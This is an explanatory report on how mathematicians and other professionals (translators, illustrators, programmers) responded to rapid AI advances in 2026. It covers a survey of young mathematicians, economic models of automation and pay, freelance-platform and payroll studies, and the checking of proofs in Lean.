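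The International Congress of Mathematicians, held every four years, opened in Philadelphia in late July. Days earlier, Anthropic's Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about polynomial equations, and the formula was short enough to fit in a tweet. The reporter for Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians and was surprised that many were optimistic about their own work, at least for the near future. Yu Deng, who had just received a Fields Medal, predicted that people would come up with the theories and AI would handle some of the technical details. Deng said that as AI got stronger, "we'll redefine what are technical details", which is the same idea as Ellenberg's reclassification.

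Jacob Tsimerman, who received a Fields Medal at the same congress, announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" at the work of professional mathematicians very soon. Several people had told the reporter that AI would not be good at building theories. Tsimerman answered that people had once said AI would never do mathematics, and later that it could win contests but would never do research. He and the optimists largely agreed about what AI could do at the time, but disagreed about whether to plan for those abilities or for those of later systems.

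The way mathematicians used AI may also explain some of their optimism. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon said that many colleagues used it as a powerful search engine, which felt less threatening than a system that proves theorems. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez had ChatGPT construct an example that would have been very hard to find otherwise, but the example was one part of a larger project. The unit distance result came from an internal model that mathematicians could not try on their own problems. Avigad also thought that younger mathematicians were more anxious because they were less established.

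Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, describes a darker mood at the same congress. Many people in a packed ballroom felt lost as Tao spoke of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". The two accounts are compatible, since a mathematician can find AI helpful this year and still worry about what the profession will be for in ten years. Neither reporter interviewed a random sample, so we can't tell from their accounts how common either feeling was.

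The results came faster in August. OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems on August 1, all with computer-checked proofs. Duminil-Copin, who had described AI models as a help with writing eight months earlier, reported that the best ones surpassed him on some tasks. The same month, a mathematician named Weinreich argued for total opposition to AI in mathematics, a position few people had defended publicly before.

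### September to November 2026

On 8 September OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The proof showed that it can, if a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. News reports treated this as the solution of a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward. Liu considers the problem with a force much easier and less interesting than the problem without one.

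Three days later, Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, who had won their medals between 1978 and 2026. They had drafted it in about a week, and Tao regretted that they had no time to consult more widely, as the Leiden group had done. Anyone could sign it, and more than 7,200 mathematicians did within days, according to the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026). The faster response suggests that alarm had grown since June, though 25 famous names would have attracted signatures anyway.

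The medallists argue that AI companies harm mathematics by treating its famous problems as a benchmark. They write that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, a view with a long history among mathematicians. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem almost certainly had a new idea, which others spent years discussing, simplifying and eventually putting into textbooks. If solutions arrive faster than people can absorb them, mathematicians will accumulate true statements without going through that process. The medallists also object to announcements rushed out before anyone has isolated the new methods or cited earlier work.

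They extend both complaints to other fields. They write that the rushed announcements raise serious questions of attribution and plagiarism, "as in all creative professions", and that the problems of mathematics are similar to those of other scientific and creative professions.

The main objection had shifted since June. The Leiden drafters began their list of threats with AI's plausible but unreliable proofs, and advised policymakers not to believe the hype. The medallists begin by conceding that AI can solve major problems in many fields, and object to what this success will do. An AI that makes fewer mistakes addresses the first Leiden complaint but makes the medallists' complaint more pressing, because it produces even more theorems that nobody has had time to understand.

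Deng signed the declaration seven weeks after calling himself one of the more optimistic people at the congress. He may not have changed his mind, since the declaration also accepts that AI could enhance and accelerate "genuine mathematical study". The change in Tao's position is better documented. Tao had been publicly optimistic for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026). In September Tao looked back on "that infamous advertisement" with mixed feelings and wrote that the situation had deteriorated markedly. That week other mathematicians launched an Association for Human Mathematics, which they had been preparing since before the Navier–Stokes result.

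On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts after trying about 4,000 problems. Liu groups the manuscripts into 372 families of results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 63 percent of the 372 were full solutions and 42 percent came with a complete computer-checked proof. They also report that OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen within days. They put the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. One result was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal", one mathematician said in The New York Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

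The full solutions amount to about 6 percent of the problems OpenAI tried. If companies made two such attempts a year, each solving 6 percent of the remaining problems, a doctoral student who chose one of these problems for a thesis would face about a two in five chance of AI solving it during a four-year doctorate. The real risk could be higher, because the models keep improving, or lower for a student who picks a question that nobody has published.

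*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a Proofs and Prompts blog post, collects mathematicians' first responses, signed without rank or university. Roman Sauer was "stunned" to recognise one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, and called the solutions deeply creative. Tim Santens had thought of the weaker Riemann result as "complete science fiction", and concluded that mathematical research would have to change massively. Often the same person expressed both admiration and alarm, so these mathematicians are hard to sort into supporters and opponents.

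A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. DeepTech reports that a month earlier Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove it together around 2050. Also on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who had steered Claude towards the Riemann proof, and Tristan Buckmaster posted a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without outside force. An Italian mathematician who had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for almost 12 years rushed to release an unfinished manuscript.

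Even then, not all mathematicians were alarmed. Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medallist who is preparing a journal of AI-assisted mathematics in China, called the Riemann proof a good omen and the start of a new era. He thinks mathematics will become more like an experimental science, in which the machine often gives the answer first and people work out the reasons and decide what to ask next. The board of the German Mathematical Society had been more defensive a week before the proof, insisting that mathematicians do more than check what machines produce and calling for better conditions for young researchers. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), at MIT, had argued in *Mathematics of the Future* that the profession should stop organising itself around who proved what first. They want hiring committees to rely less on papers alone and more on talks, discussion and oral examination.

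### The survey of young mathematicians

Nearly all the people quoted so far have permanent posts. Brandenberger and two other graduate students at MIT surveyed mathematicians who don't. The survey ran from 17 September to 8 October, and almost all of the 268 responses came in before OpenAI's October release. About 85 percent of respondents were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. They came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the US. The organisers asked colleagues elsewhere to pass the form on to their departments, often by mailing list, and it also spread through group chats and word of mouth.

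They warn that the survey "should not be seen as a rigorous scientific data collection effort". They call it an informal temperature check and say their own views may have affected the questions and whom they contacted.

The most widely reported question was whether "the probability of you continuing in academic math after your PhD/postdoc" had "increased or decreased over the last couple of months". It had decreased for 69.9 percent. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports from the survey's charts that it had increased for 9 percent. DeepTech's headline misreported the result as seventy percent of graduate students thinking of quitting. The question covered only the direction of the change, so the 69.9 percent would include a student whose chance of staying fell from 95 to 90 percent as well as one whose chance fell from 80 to 10.

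The other answers were also lopsided. Asked whether AI would make it "harder or easier for you to get a tenure-track job", 76 percent expected it to be harder and 7 percent easier. About 77 percent felt less motivated to do research because of AI, and 10 percent felt more motivated. If AI solved a problem they had worked on, 86 people would be very unhappy and six very happy. According to DeepTech, more than half would no longer want a career in mathematics if the main creative task became "proof digestion", which means helping a community understand a proof after it has been checked, for example by giving talks and writing survey papers.

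The survey question "If you use AI for your research, do you enjoy doing so?" drew 230 answers, 55 percent of them negative and 31 percent positive. Still, of the 181 people who answered a question about how they pay for their subscriptions, 62 percent said they paid out of their own pocket. DeepTech adds that about 17 percent of all respondents spend 200 dollars a month on the top version of ChatGPT. But the survey asked about models and payment separately, so a supervisor or university may be paying for some of those subscriptions.

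Self-selection probably makes these results too pessimistic, but it is unlikely to have reversed them. Respondents who said their chance of staying had fallen outnumbered those who said it had risen by almost eight to one. Departmental mailing lists also reach indifferent and enthusiastic students, so it is hard to believe that worried students were eight times as likely to answer.

Some respondents use AI heavily and are glad of it. One reported a significant gain in "speed and strength of results", and another said AI was probably at least as helpful as a supervisor. A third did not mind AI taking over the discovery of theorems because "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine". One hoped that publications would lose their value and so end the pressure to publish constantly. Another called the medallists' declaration "stupid and sad" and thought they should have stayed up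 all night reading the Navier–Stokes proof instead.

One heavy user can now pursue several projects at once and spends more time on the big picture, but expects AI to overtake people at that too within a year, and is "much more pessimistic about the future" as a result. By contrast, another respondent found AI incapable of original research and suspected that colleagues who praised it were being modest about their own work. Several others considered the whole subject a narrow concern compared with the danger that AI might kill everyone.

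Some respondents have also stopped sharing work in progress, or now leave open problems out of their papers, for fear that someone will give them to an AI. One laboratory had agreed to solve a problem largely without AI and showed it, unfinished, to a visiting graduate student, who later sent the laboratory's head an AI-generated proof without warning. Withholding work makes sense for any one person who needs publications to get a job, but when many people do it, young mathematicians lose the conversations through which they find problems and collaborators.

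The survey leaves out everyone with a permanent post. In November the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) drew attention to an anonymous poll that partly fills this gap, since it is open to anyone who has published an article in a mathematics journal in the past five years. The poll is also biased, because it excludes students who have submitted a paper but not published one. After answering each statement, participants see how others voted, which may influence their later answers.

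### Mathematicians beside the other professions

The main surveys of the different professions asked different questions, recruited people in different ways and took place up to two years apart.

| Group | When they answered | How they were reached | Opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freelance writers on Toloka | Around the start of 2025 | Paid invitation on the platform | 18% saw a significant threat to jobs, 23% a minor one |
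| Visual artists | October 2025 to January 2026 | Mostly a call on social media | 99% disliked generative AI |
| Quebec translators | November and December 2025 | Invitation to all members of their association | Just over a quarter positive, 44% mixed, just over a fifth negative |
| Programmers | 2026 | Mainly Stack Overflow's own website, blog and mailing list | 62% favourable to AI tools at work, 22% unfavourable |
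| Young mathematicians | September and October 2026 | Departmental mailing lists and word of mouth | 55% of those using AI for research disliked doing so, 31% liked it |

Mathematicians almost certainly use AI more than illustrators do. At least 230 of the 268 young mathematicians answered a question meant for people who use AI in research, while 85 percent of the visual artists never used it in their work. Self-selection alone could explain this gap only if artists who avoid AI were more than 30 times as likely to answer the survey as artists who use it. The artists' recruitment was lopsided, but probably not enough to make that large a difference. The artists answered up to a year before the mathematicians, and the Chinese digital painters changed their minds about AI in less than a year, so the gap may have narrowed since.

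Young mathematicians also seem to be less happy with AI than programmers are. Programmers who view AI favourably outnumber those who view it unfavourably by almost three to one, while young mathematicians who dislike using AI outnumber those who like it by nearly two to one. Both surveys date from 2026, so the programmers weren't judging much older tools. The wording accounts for part of the difference, because a programmer can view a tool favourably without enjoying it, but wording alone is unlikely to produce a reversal that large. However, the mathematicians were at the start of their academic careers, while the programmers were of all ages. Junior programmers compete with coding agents for their first jobs and may feel much as the young mathematicians do.

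The 29 percent of Quebec translators who were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI can't be compared with the 69.9 percent figure for mathematicians, because the surveys asked different questions. A translator whose chance of leaving had risen from 5 to 10 percent would probably answer no to the Quebec question and yes to the mathematicians'. The samples also differ, since most of the translators had worked for more than ten years, while most of the mathematicians were still students, who can change course more easily.

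The belief that mathematicians are more open to AI than artists is therefore truer of what they do than of how they feel, since most of the young mathematicians who use AI in their research don't enjoy it. No one surveyed the same mathematicians before and after the summer, so the evidence for a decline comes from statements that well-known people made at known dates and from young researchers' accounts of their own recent months. Researchers did follow the Chinese painters from year to year, and found that they had warmed to AI within two years of their low point.

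Mathematicians may recover in the same way. One respondent to Brandenberger and colleagues' survey thought that many mathematicians were grieving and would feel more positive in time. A later survey could also show more positive views without anyone changing their mind, if mathematicians who dislike AI leave the profession. Among young mathematicians who answered the question about enjoying AI, 55 percent disliked using it and 31 percent liked it. If half of those who disliked it left and everyone else stayed, 43 percent of those remaining would like it and 38 percent would dislike it.

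## How automation changes the demand for skilled work and its pay

If an AI tool made illustrators and programmers twice as fast, illustrators might end up with less work and programmers with more. A publisher needs only one cover for each book, however cheap illustration becomes, but a company that can get a program written for half the price may commission several that it used to do without.

### When cheaper work means more work

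The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 1 percent price cut raises the quantity bought by half a percent.

Suppose a tool multiplies a person's output per hour by a, and competition forces people to pass the whole saving on to their customers. At an unchanged hourly rate, the price of a piece of work falls to 1/a of what it was. If the elasticity is e at every price, customers then buy a^e times as much. But each hour now yields a times as much, so the hours of human work change by a factor of

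a^e / a = a^(e − 1).

For a tool that doubles output per hour, a is 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 41 percent more and the hours of work fall to about 71 percent of their old level. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 2.8 times as much and the hours rise to about 141 percent of their old level. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the hours stay the same.

This calculation assumes that people enter or leave the profession until hourly pay returns to its original level, but a translator with 20 years' experience can't quickly become a nurse. If nobody leaves and everyone keeps working the same hours, the profession's output doubles and prices must fall until customers buy all of it. Hourly pay is then multiplied by a^(1 − 1/e).

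| Elasticity | Hours of work, if hourly pay stays the same | Hourly pay, if hours stay the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 71% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 141% | 126% |

Real professions fall somewhere between the two columns. When demand is inelastic, workers who cannot move to other work lose half their hourly pay, a larger loss than the 29 percent fall in hours that would occur if some of them could leave.

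Measured productivity gains in writing are not far below a doubling. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a paper on freelancers in Bangladesh, cites an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which ChatGPT cut the time college-educated professionals spent on writing tasks by 40 percent and raised the quality of the results by 18 percent. With that time saving, output per hour (*a*) rises to about 1.67 times its earlier level. Hours worked would then fall to 77 percent of their earlier level if the elasticity of demand were 0.5, or rise to 129 percent if it were 1.5.

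Automation was already changing the demand for translation before most people had heard of generative AI. Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* reported in 2023 that a machine draft corrected by a person cost about 40 percent less than a translation from scratch, and that clients had more text translated as a result. If the time needed also fell by 40 percent, clients would have had to order two thirds more text to keep translators as busy as before.

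The formula can fail in several ways. If an agency keeps the saving instead of lowering its prices, its customers order the same amount as before, and a tool that doubles output per hour halves the hours of work, whatever the elasticity. The agency may also overestimate how much time the tool saves, and cut the rates it pays freelancers by more than they can make up by working faster. Elasticity can also change as the price falls, since a company that has automated its invoices, holiday requests and stockroom may have no other programs it wants written.

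Elastic demand protects a profession only as long as customers still want a person involved. The formula assumes that every extra order requires some human time, so it fails most seriously when customers need no human at all. In the favourable case, where output per hour doubles and the elasticity is 1.5, hours rise to 141 percent of their original level. If customers then accept unchecked machine output for 29 percent of what they buy, human hours return to where they started. If they accept it for everything, human hours fall to zero, however much they buy.

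### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The formula also treats every hour of a job as equally skilled. Autor and Thompson, two economists at MIT, drop that assumption in *Expertise* (2025), using two kinds of office clerk as an example. In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the US both did a lot of routine work that computers later took over. By 2018, accounting clerks' average real wage had risen from about $13 to $18 an hour, while their number had fallen from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks' wage had dropped from about $14.30 to $12.40, while their number had almost tripled to 1.48 million.

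In Autor and Thompson's model, a job is a bundle of tasks of varying difficulty, and a worker must be able to do every task that machines don't do, so the hardest remaining task determines who can do the job. Accounting software took over filing and arithmetic, so accounting clerks spent more of their time on discrepancies and other problems that require training. They became more productive at work that few others could do, and their pay rose. Computers took over the hard part of the inventory clerk's job, such as working out prices, and left mostly counting and stocking shelves. Many more people could do that work, and competition from them held wages down.

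Autor and Thompson compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations to find which tasks each had lost or gained. They judged how much expertise a task needs from the words used to describe it, on the theory that specialised work calls for rare words that belong to one field. Pay tended to rise and employment to fall in occupations that lost easy tasks, and the opposite tended to happen in those that lost hard ones. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), they estimate a wage gain of 18 percent for a one-standard-deviation rise in the expertise a job requires.

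The pay results are easier to interpret than the employment results. There may be fewer accounting clerks because fewer people qualify, as the model implies, or because companies need a limited amount of accounting and each clerk now does more of it. The model rules out the second explanation by assuming an elasticity above 1, but Autor and Thompson acknowledge in a footnote that this explanation remains plausible. Their evidence also comes from decades in which computers followed explicit rules. They discuss a future in which machines do the expert work better and more cheaply than people, in which case it would matter much less which tasks remain.

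A task can be easy in one job and hard in another. Autor and Thompson suggest that basic coding may be a minor chore for a senior software engineer but a specialised skill for a junior developer. An AI that writes basic code could then raise the senior's pay and reduce the junior's, even though both are programmers.

The same reasoning explains much of the contrast between programmers and translators. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* argues that typing out code is the laborious part of an experienced developer's job, and that coding agents leave more time for deciding what to build and coordinating with other people. Translators have lost the part of their job that required the most thought, working out how to convey meaning and context in another language, but still have to check translations.

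### Translators since 2010

Translation is the best profession for studying slow effects, because free machine translation reached the public long before ChatGPT. Google released Translate as a phone app in 2010, and people in some parts of the US used it more than people in others. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets and found that translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. Demand for workers who speak Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German fell too.

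A simple comparison like this could mislead, since places with many phone users may differ in other ways that affect translators. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that affects how much people use the app but shouldn't affect translators' jobs in any other way. They also ran placebo tests, which look for the same pattern where machine translation shouldn't produce one. The negative relationship held up. In an essay for the Convoco foundation, Frey estimates that machine translation reduced the number of translator jobs in the US by about 28,000 between 2010 and 2023, even though the translation industry grew over the same period.

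That estimate could be too low, because translators often work for clients elsewhere. If a company in Boston replaces a translator in Texas with Google Translate, the job disappears in Texas, so comparing the two places understates the effect.

The Financial Times reports, using official figures for employees, that the number of interpreters and translators in the US climbed steeply until about 2010 and then almost stopped growing. Their share of all US jobs is now nearly 20 percent below its peak, and their typical wage has dropped below the economy-wide average. Freelancers, who have no long-term contracts, have probably done worse.

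Some of the steepest cuts are in the rates for post-editing. One Czech subtitle translator told the newspaper that a large agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to machine drafts. That translator would have to work 3.3 times as fast to earn the same per hour. Working only 1.5 times as fast would bring in 45 percent of the old hourly pay. Another translator reported that agencies for legal, financial and academic texts had cut their rates per word by about half. A third, in Taiwan, said that checking a draft thoroughly is two or three times as hard as translating, because it means reading the original and the translation together. These are individual accounts, but they show how an agency can cut pay by more than its tool saves in time.

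This only partly fits Autor and Thompson's model. As the model predicts, pay has fallen and less experienced people have entered the field, since many veterans refuse post-editing. The model also predicts that a job becomes more common when its hard tasks are automated, but translators have become a smaller share of the workforce. The most likely explanation is that more translations also need no human work. According to the Financial Times, more companies are dropping the human check.

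### Freelancers after ChatGPT

The Quebec translators surveyed by Bowker and Rodrigues commonly reported losing work, but a translator whose client stops sending work can rarely be sure why. The client may have switched to AI, hired someone cheaper or gone out of business. Freelance platforms, where clients advertise short jobs and freelancers bid for them, keep records that allow a better test of AI's effect. After an AI tool comes out, researchers compare the change in work in the fields it affects with the change over the same months in fields it hardly affects. This removes the influence of anything that affects both equally, such as a recession. The method assumes that work in both sets of fields would have changed in the same way without the tool.

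In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou report fairly small losses for freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelancing platforms. In the six to eight months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, freelancers in fields such as copyediting and proofreading won about 2 percent fewer contracts a month and earned about 5 percent less than they otherwise would have. The losses were still growing when the study ended. The researchers may have underestimated the effect, because the fields they expected AI to leave alone included data entry, and a chatbot can do some of that work.

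Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, counted job advertisements on a large freelance platform and found a much bigger drop. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs that are easy to automate had fallen by 21 percent compared with posts for manual-intensive work. The Decoder reports that they used 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, and that posts for writing fell by 30 percent and those for software and web development by 21 percent. The gap between 2 percent and 21 percent may partly reflect the many posts that never lead to a contract, and the jobs easiest to give to a chatbot may also be those that paid freelancers least.

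Another study found that web developers gained work and income, which is harder to explain. In *AI and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) followed freelancers on one platform from May 2022 to October 2023. They matched translators and web developers with freelancers of similar experience, prices and ratings in construction design, where ChatGPT was of little use. After ChatGPT's release, translators accepted 9.0 percent fewer jobs and earned 29.7 percent less than their matches. Web developers accepted 6.4 percent more jobs and earned 66.5 percent more than theirs.

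The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the size of the changes in earnings. In about four fifths of the months in the data, a freelancer accepted no job in their field and earned nothing from it. Qiao and colleagues analysed the logarithm of earnings, and zero has no logarithm. Researchers usually get around this by adding a dollar or so to every figure, but then going from nothing to one small job counts as a very large increase, and the estimated percentage change in earnings depends on the amount added.

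The findings on web developers may appear to conflict because the studies counted different things. Demirci and colleagues counted advertisements, while Qiao and colleagues counted jobs accepted by freelancers who were already active before November 2022. A client who would once have posted three small coding jobs may now do two of them with ChatGPT and pay an experienced developer for a larger third. The number of posts would then fall while established developers earned more. This explanation is a guess, because the studies also differed in their platforms and comparison groups.

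Qiao and colleagues explain the contrast they found between translators and web developers with a model of competing freelancers. In the model, better AI lowers the cost of doing a job but also takes away some of the customers. While AI is weak, the saving matters more, and each improvement raises freelancers' income. Past a certain point, which the researchers call the inflection point, each improvement lowers income because the lost customers matter more. In this account, translators had already passed that point when ChatGPT arrived, and web developers had not.

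They checked the idea against the release of GPT-4 in 2023, using 13 fields of work. Some fields gained from both ChatGPT and GPT-4, others lost from both, and some gained from ChatGPT but lost from GPT-4. As the model predicts, none went from losing to gaining. Two releases are limited evidence, but the model gives reason not to read too much into the web developers' good year. That was before coding agents, and what helped developers in 2023 may no longer help them.

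The evidence on image work is thinner and less consistent. Hui and colleagues found that the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney reduced contracts and earnings in design and image work by about as much as ChatGPT did for text. Demirci and colleagues found a 17 percent drop in posts for image creation, according to *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) names graphic design and 3D modelling as the work affected. But *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found no fall in demand for image work, though it found a clear one in other fields where AI can do the work. The study's researchers attributed this to the narrow scope of the image tools of the time, according to *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026). If so, later tools should have had more effect. Two of the three studies found losses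 even with the early tools, so illustrators' complaints about lost commissions are probably well founded.

The findings also conflict on whether skill protects freelancers. On Upwork, the best-rated freelancers in each affected field lost more than less successful ones. Hui and colleagues suggest that AI let cheaper freelancers produce work nearly as good, so clients had less reason to pay extra. Qiao and colleagues likewise found that experienced translators were more likely than beginners to leave the market. But they also cite a 2022 study by Lysyakov and Viswanathan, in which lower-tier designers tended to leave an online market threatened by image-generating AI, while top designers could become more active. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), Teutloff and colleagues found that demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices in work that AI complements, such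 as programming machine-learning systems.

In Autor and Thompson's model, the effect on workers depends on which part of the job AI does. If it does the hard part, novices catch up and the best workers can no longer charge a premium, but if it does the easy part, novices lose the jobs they used to start in.

### Artists and laypeople with the same image generator

For illustrators, much depends on whether their skill is still worth anything when they use the same tool as everyone else. Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* with 50 professional artists, who averaged 22 years of work in visual art, and 49 laypeople with similar education and the same mix of native and non-native English speakers.

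Participants used the image generator Stable Diffusion XL Turbo. In four trials, they had two minutes to describe a picture in up to 30 words so that the generator would copy it as closely as possible. In four more, they tried to get an image as different as possible from the one shown, but the opening words of their description were fixed. In every trial, the generator produced four versions and participants chose the best. A second AI model then scored each image's similarity to the original, with 1 meaning identical.

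The artists did slightly better at both tasks. Their copies scored about 0.90, which was 0.03 more than the laypeople's. In the creative task, their images were 0.02 further from the original than the laypeople's. Being an artist accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in the copying scores and 1 percent in the creative scores. The artists were no better at picking the best of the four versions, perhaps because the versions tended to look very similar.

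Eisenmann and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, write the descriptions. It matched the artists at copying and beat their average in the creative task, although the best individual images came from people. A client who wants a good picture but doesn't need the best one might therefore not need an artist even to operate the tool.

The experiment leaves out most of what an illustrator would bring to a commission, since participants couldn't sketch, paint over a mistake or ask the client what the picture was for. The creative task rewarded difference, so a bizarre image could outscore a beautiful one. A thirty-word description also gave artists little room to use 22 years of experience. The researchers didn't ask the same people to draw by hand, so we can't calculate how much the tool narrowed the gap, though it seems very unlikely that laypeople with pencils would have come this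 close. The results suggest that a professional's skill adds little for a client who would be happy with whatever a single short description produces. Artists who can still charge more must be selling something else, such as a consistent style over forty pages or an understanding of what the client meant.

### Young programmers and other beginners

Most programmers are salaried, so freelance platforms provide little evidence about them. The most detailed evidence on salaried workers comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do. AI can do many of the tasks in software development.

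They found no sign of mass job losses. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of workers their age in less exposed jobs. That gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 percent.

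This happened mainly because companies hired fewer beginners. Young people who already had such jobs were no more likely to leave or lose them than before, and base pay didn't fall behind. So in the same labour market, a 45-year-old programmer could see no colleagues replaced by AI while a new graduate sent out a hundred applications without getting an interview.

The 19 percent figure covers all exposed occupations, including customer service, so it is not an estimate for programmers. The slump in technology hiring is unlikely to explain the whole gap, which remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations and technology firms.

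Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from Anthropic on what people ask Claude to do, sorted by whether users hand a task over or work with the model on it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but not where they mostly collaborate. For older workers, collaboration went with slightly rising employment. This pattern is what we would expect if AI substitutes for beginners and complements senior workers. New graduates know mostly what textbooks and university courses teach. The researchers suggest that AI is good at this codified knowledge and weaker at what people learn through years of practice.

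Education is also the study's weakest point. Employment of young workers grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the difference to 9 points, with a margin of error that just includes zero. Exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs, so anything else that makes it harder for new graduates to find work would look like an effect of AI. But if AI replaces the knowledge that a degree provides, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect. The study found a similar pattern in jobs that require no degree, which somewhat supports AI as the explanation.

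Timing is another reason for doubt. Frank and colleagues, Iscenko and Curto Millet, and others found that exposed and less exposed jobs were already diverging before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find this in their own data too, but answer that exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the fall since then can't be a simple return to normal. The fall has also continued long after interest rates peaked. Rodgers and Kassens instead attribute it to American companies now hiring and dismissing few people, which hurts anyone looking for a first job.

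The figures may not hold for the whole country. National surveys show a smaller gap in the same direction, and big firms make up a larger share of the study's sample than of the economy. In their summary of the August 2026 revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that estimates comparing workers within the same firm have become more sensitive to the method of calculation. They describe the results as a pattern and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) is part of a monthly series that will show whether the gap keeps growing.

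AI probably explains some of the fall in hiring, because the fall has grown as the tools improved and is concentrated where people hand whole tasks to them, but it is unclear how much. This pattern would also help explain why programmers have a fairly favourable opinion of AI while people entering the trade are worried, since those who never got a first programming job are unlikely to appear in a survey of how programmers feel about their tools at work.

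### Mathematicians, who have no customers

None of this carries over easily to mathematicians, because nobody buys individual theorems, so there is no price that could fall and there are no customers who might order more. Anyone can use a published proof for free, and mathematicians rarely need a second proof of the same theorem as urgently as the first, whereas every new contract needs its own translation.

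Mathematicians' salaries come from university budgets and grants, and a funder with a fixed research budget is like a customer whose price elasticity of demand is exactly 1. If each result takes half as much work, the same money pays for twice as many results, and just as many mathematicians keep their jobs. On this reasoning, even a very powerful tool would do them no financial harm, as long as the budget stays the same and has to be spent on people.

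One young mathematician imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and a postdoc at $40,000. Money that would have paid the postdoc could instead buy that much AI for 20 professors. Mathematics budgets may also shrink if ministries and donors decide that they were paying for solved problems and that a company now supplies these at its own expense. Or budgets may grow if easily produced proofs make mathematics more useful to engineers and physicists, and people are needed to explain what the proofs mean.

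Any cut in posts would fall mostly on young people, because tenure protects their professors. Suppose professors hold their posts for 30 years, so that about one post in 30 becomes vacant each year. A department that shrinks by 1 percent a year must then leave 30 percent of those vacancies unfilled. The young mathematicians who expect AI to make a tenure-track job harder to get could therefore be right even if the profession hardly shrinks.

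Academic hiring could also become harder even if no posts are cut. If the number of posts is fixed, a tool that doubles every candidate's list of papers would not increase the number hired. It would make the lists less informative, because a committee could no longer tell how much of the work shows the candidate's own ability. Candidates may have to produce twice as much just to remain as competitive as before. A freelance programmer whose output doubles, by contrast, might find more customers.

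## Whether the AI's result can be checked

Some professions can check an AI's work much more easily than others, which may also help explain their different reactions. People may accept a fallible assistant more readily when its errors are easy to detect. Stack Overflow's 2026 survey is consistent with this hypothesis, since programmers' most common reply was that they trust AI's output when they can easily verify it.

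### Proofs and programs

Of the four groups, mathematicians have the most reliable way to check an AI's result. They can use Lean, a formal language in which every term has an exact definition. Once a theorem and its proof are written in Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and regardless of how many attempts failed first.

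The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem in the file is the one people had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Stating this in Lean for all "natural numbers" makes it false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as well formed, but nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a theorem trivially true is more dangerous. If someone defined "prime" so that no number qualified, Lean would accept a very short proof that all primes have any given property.

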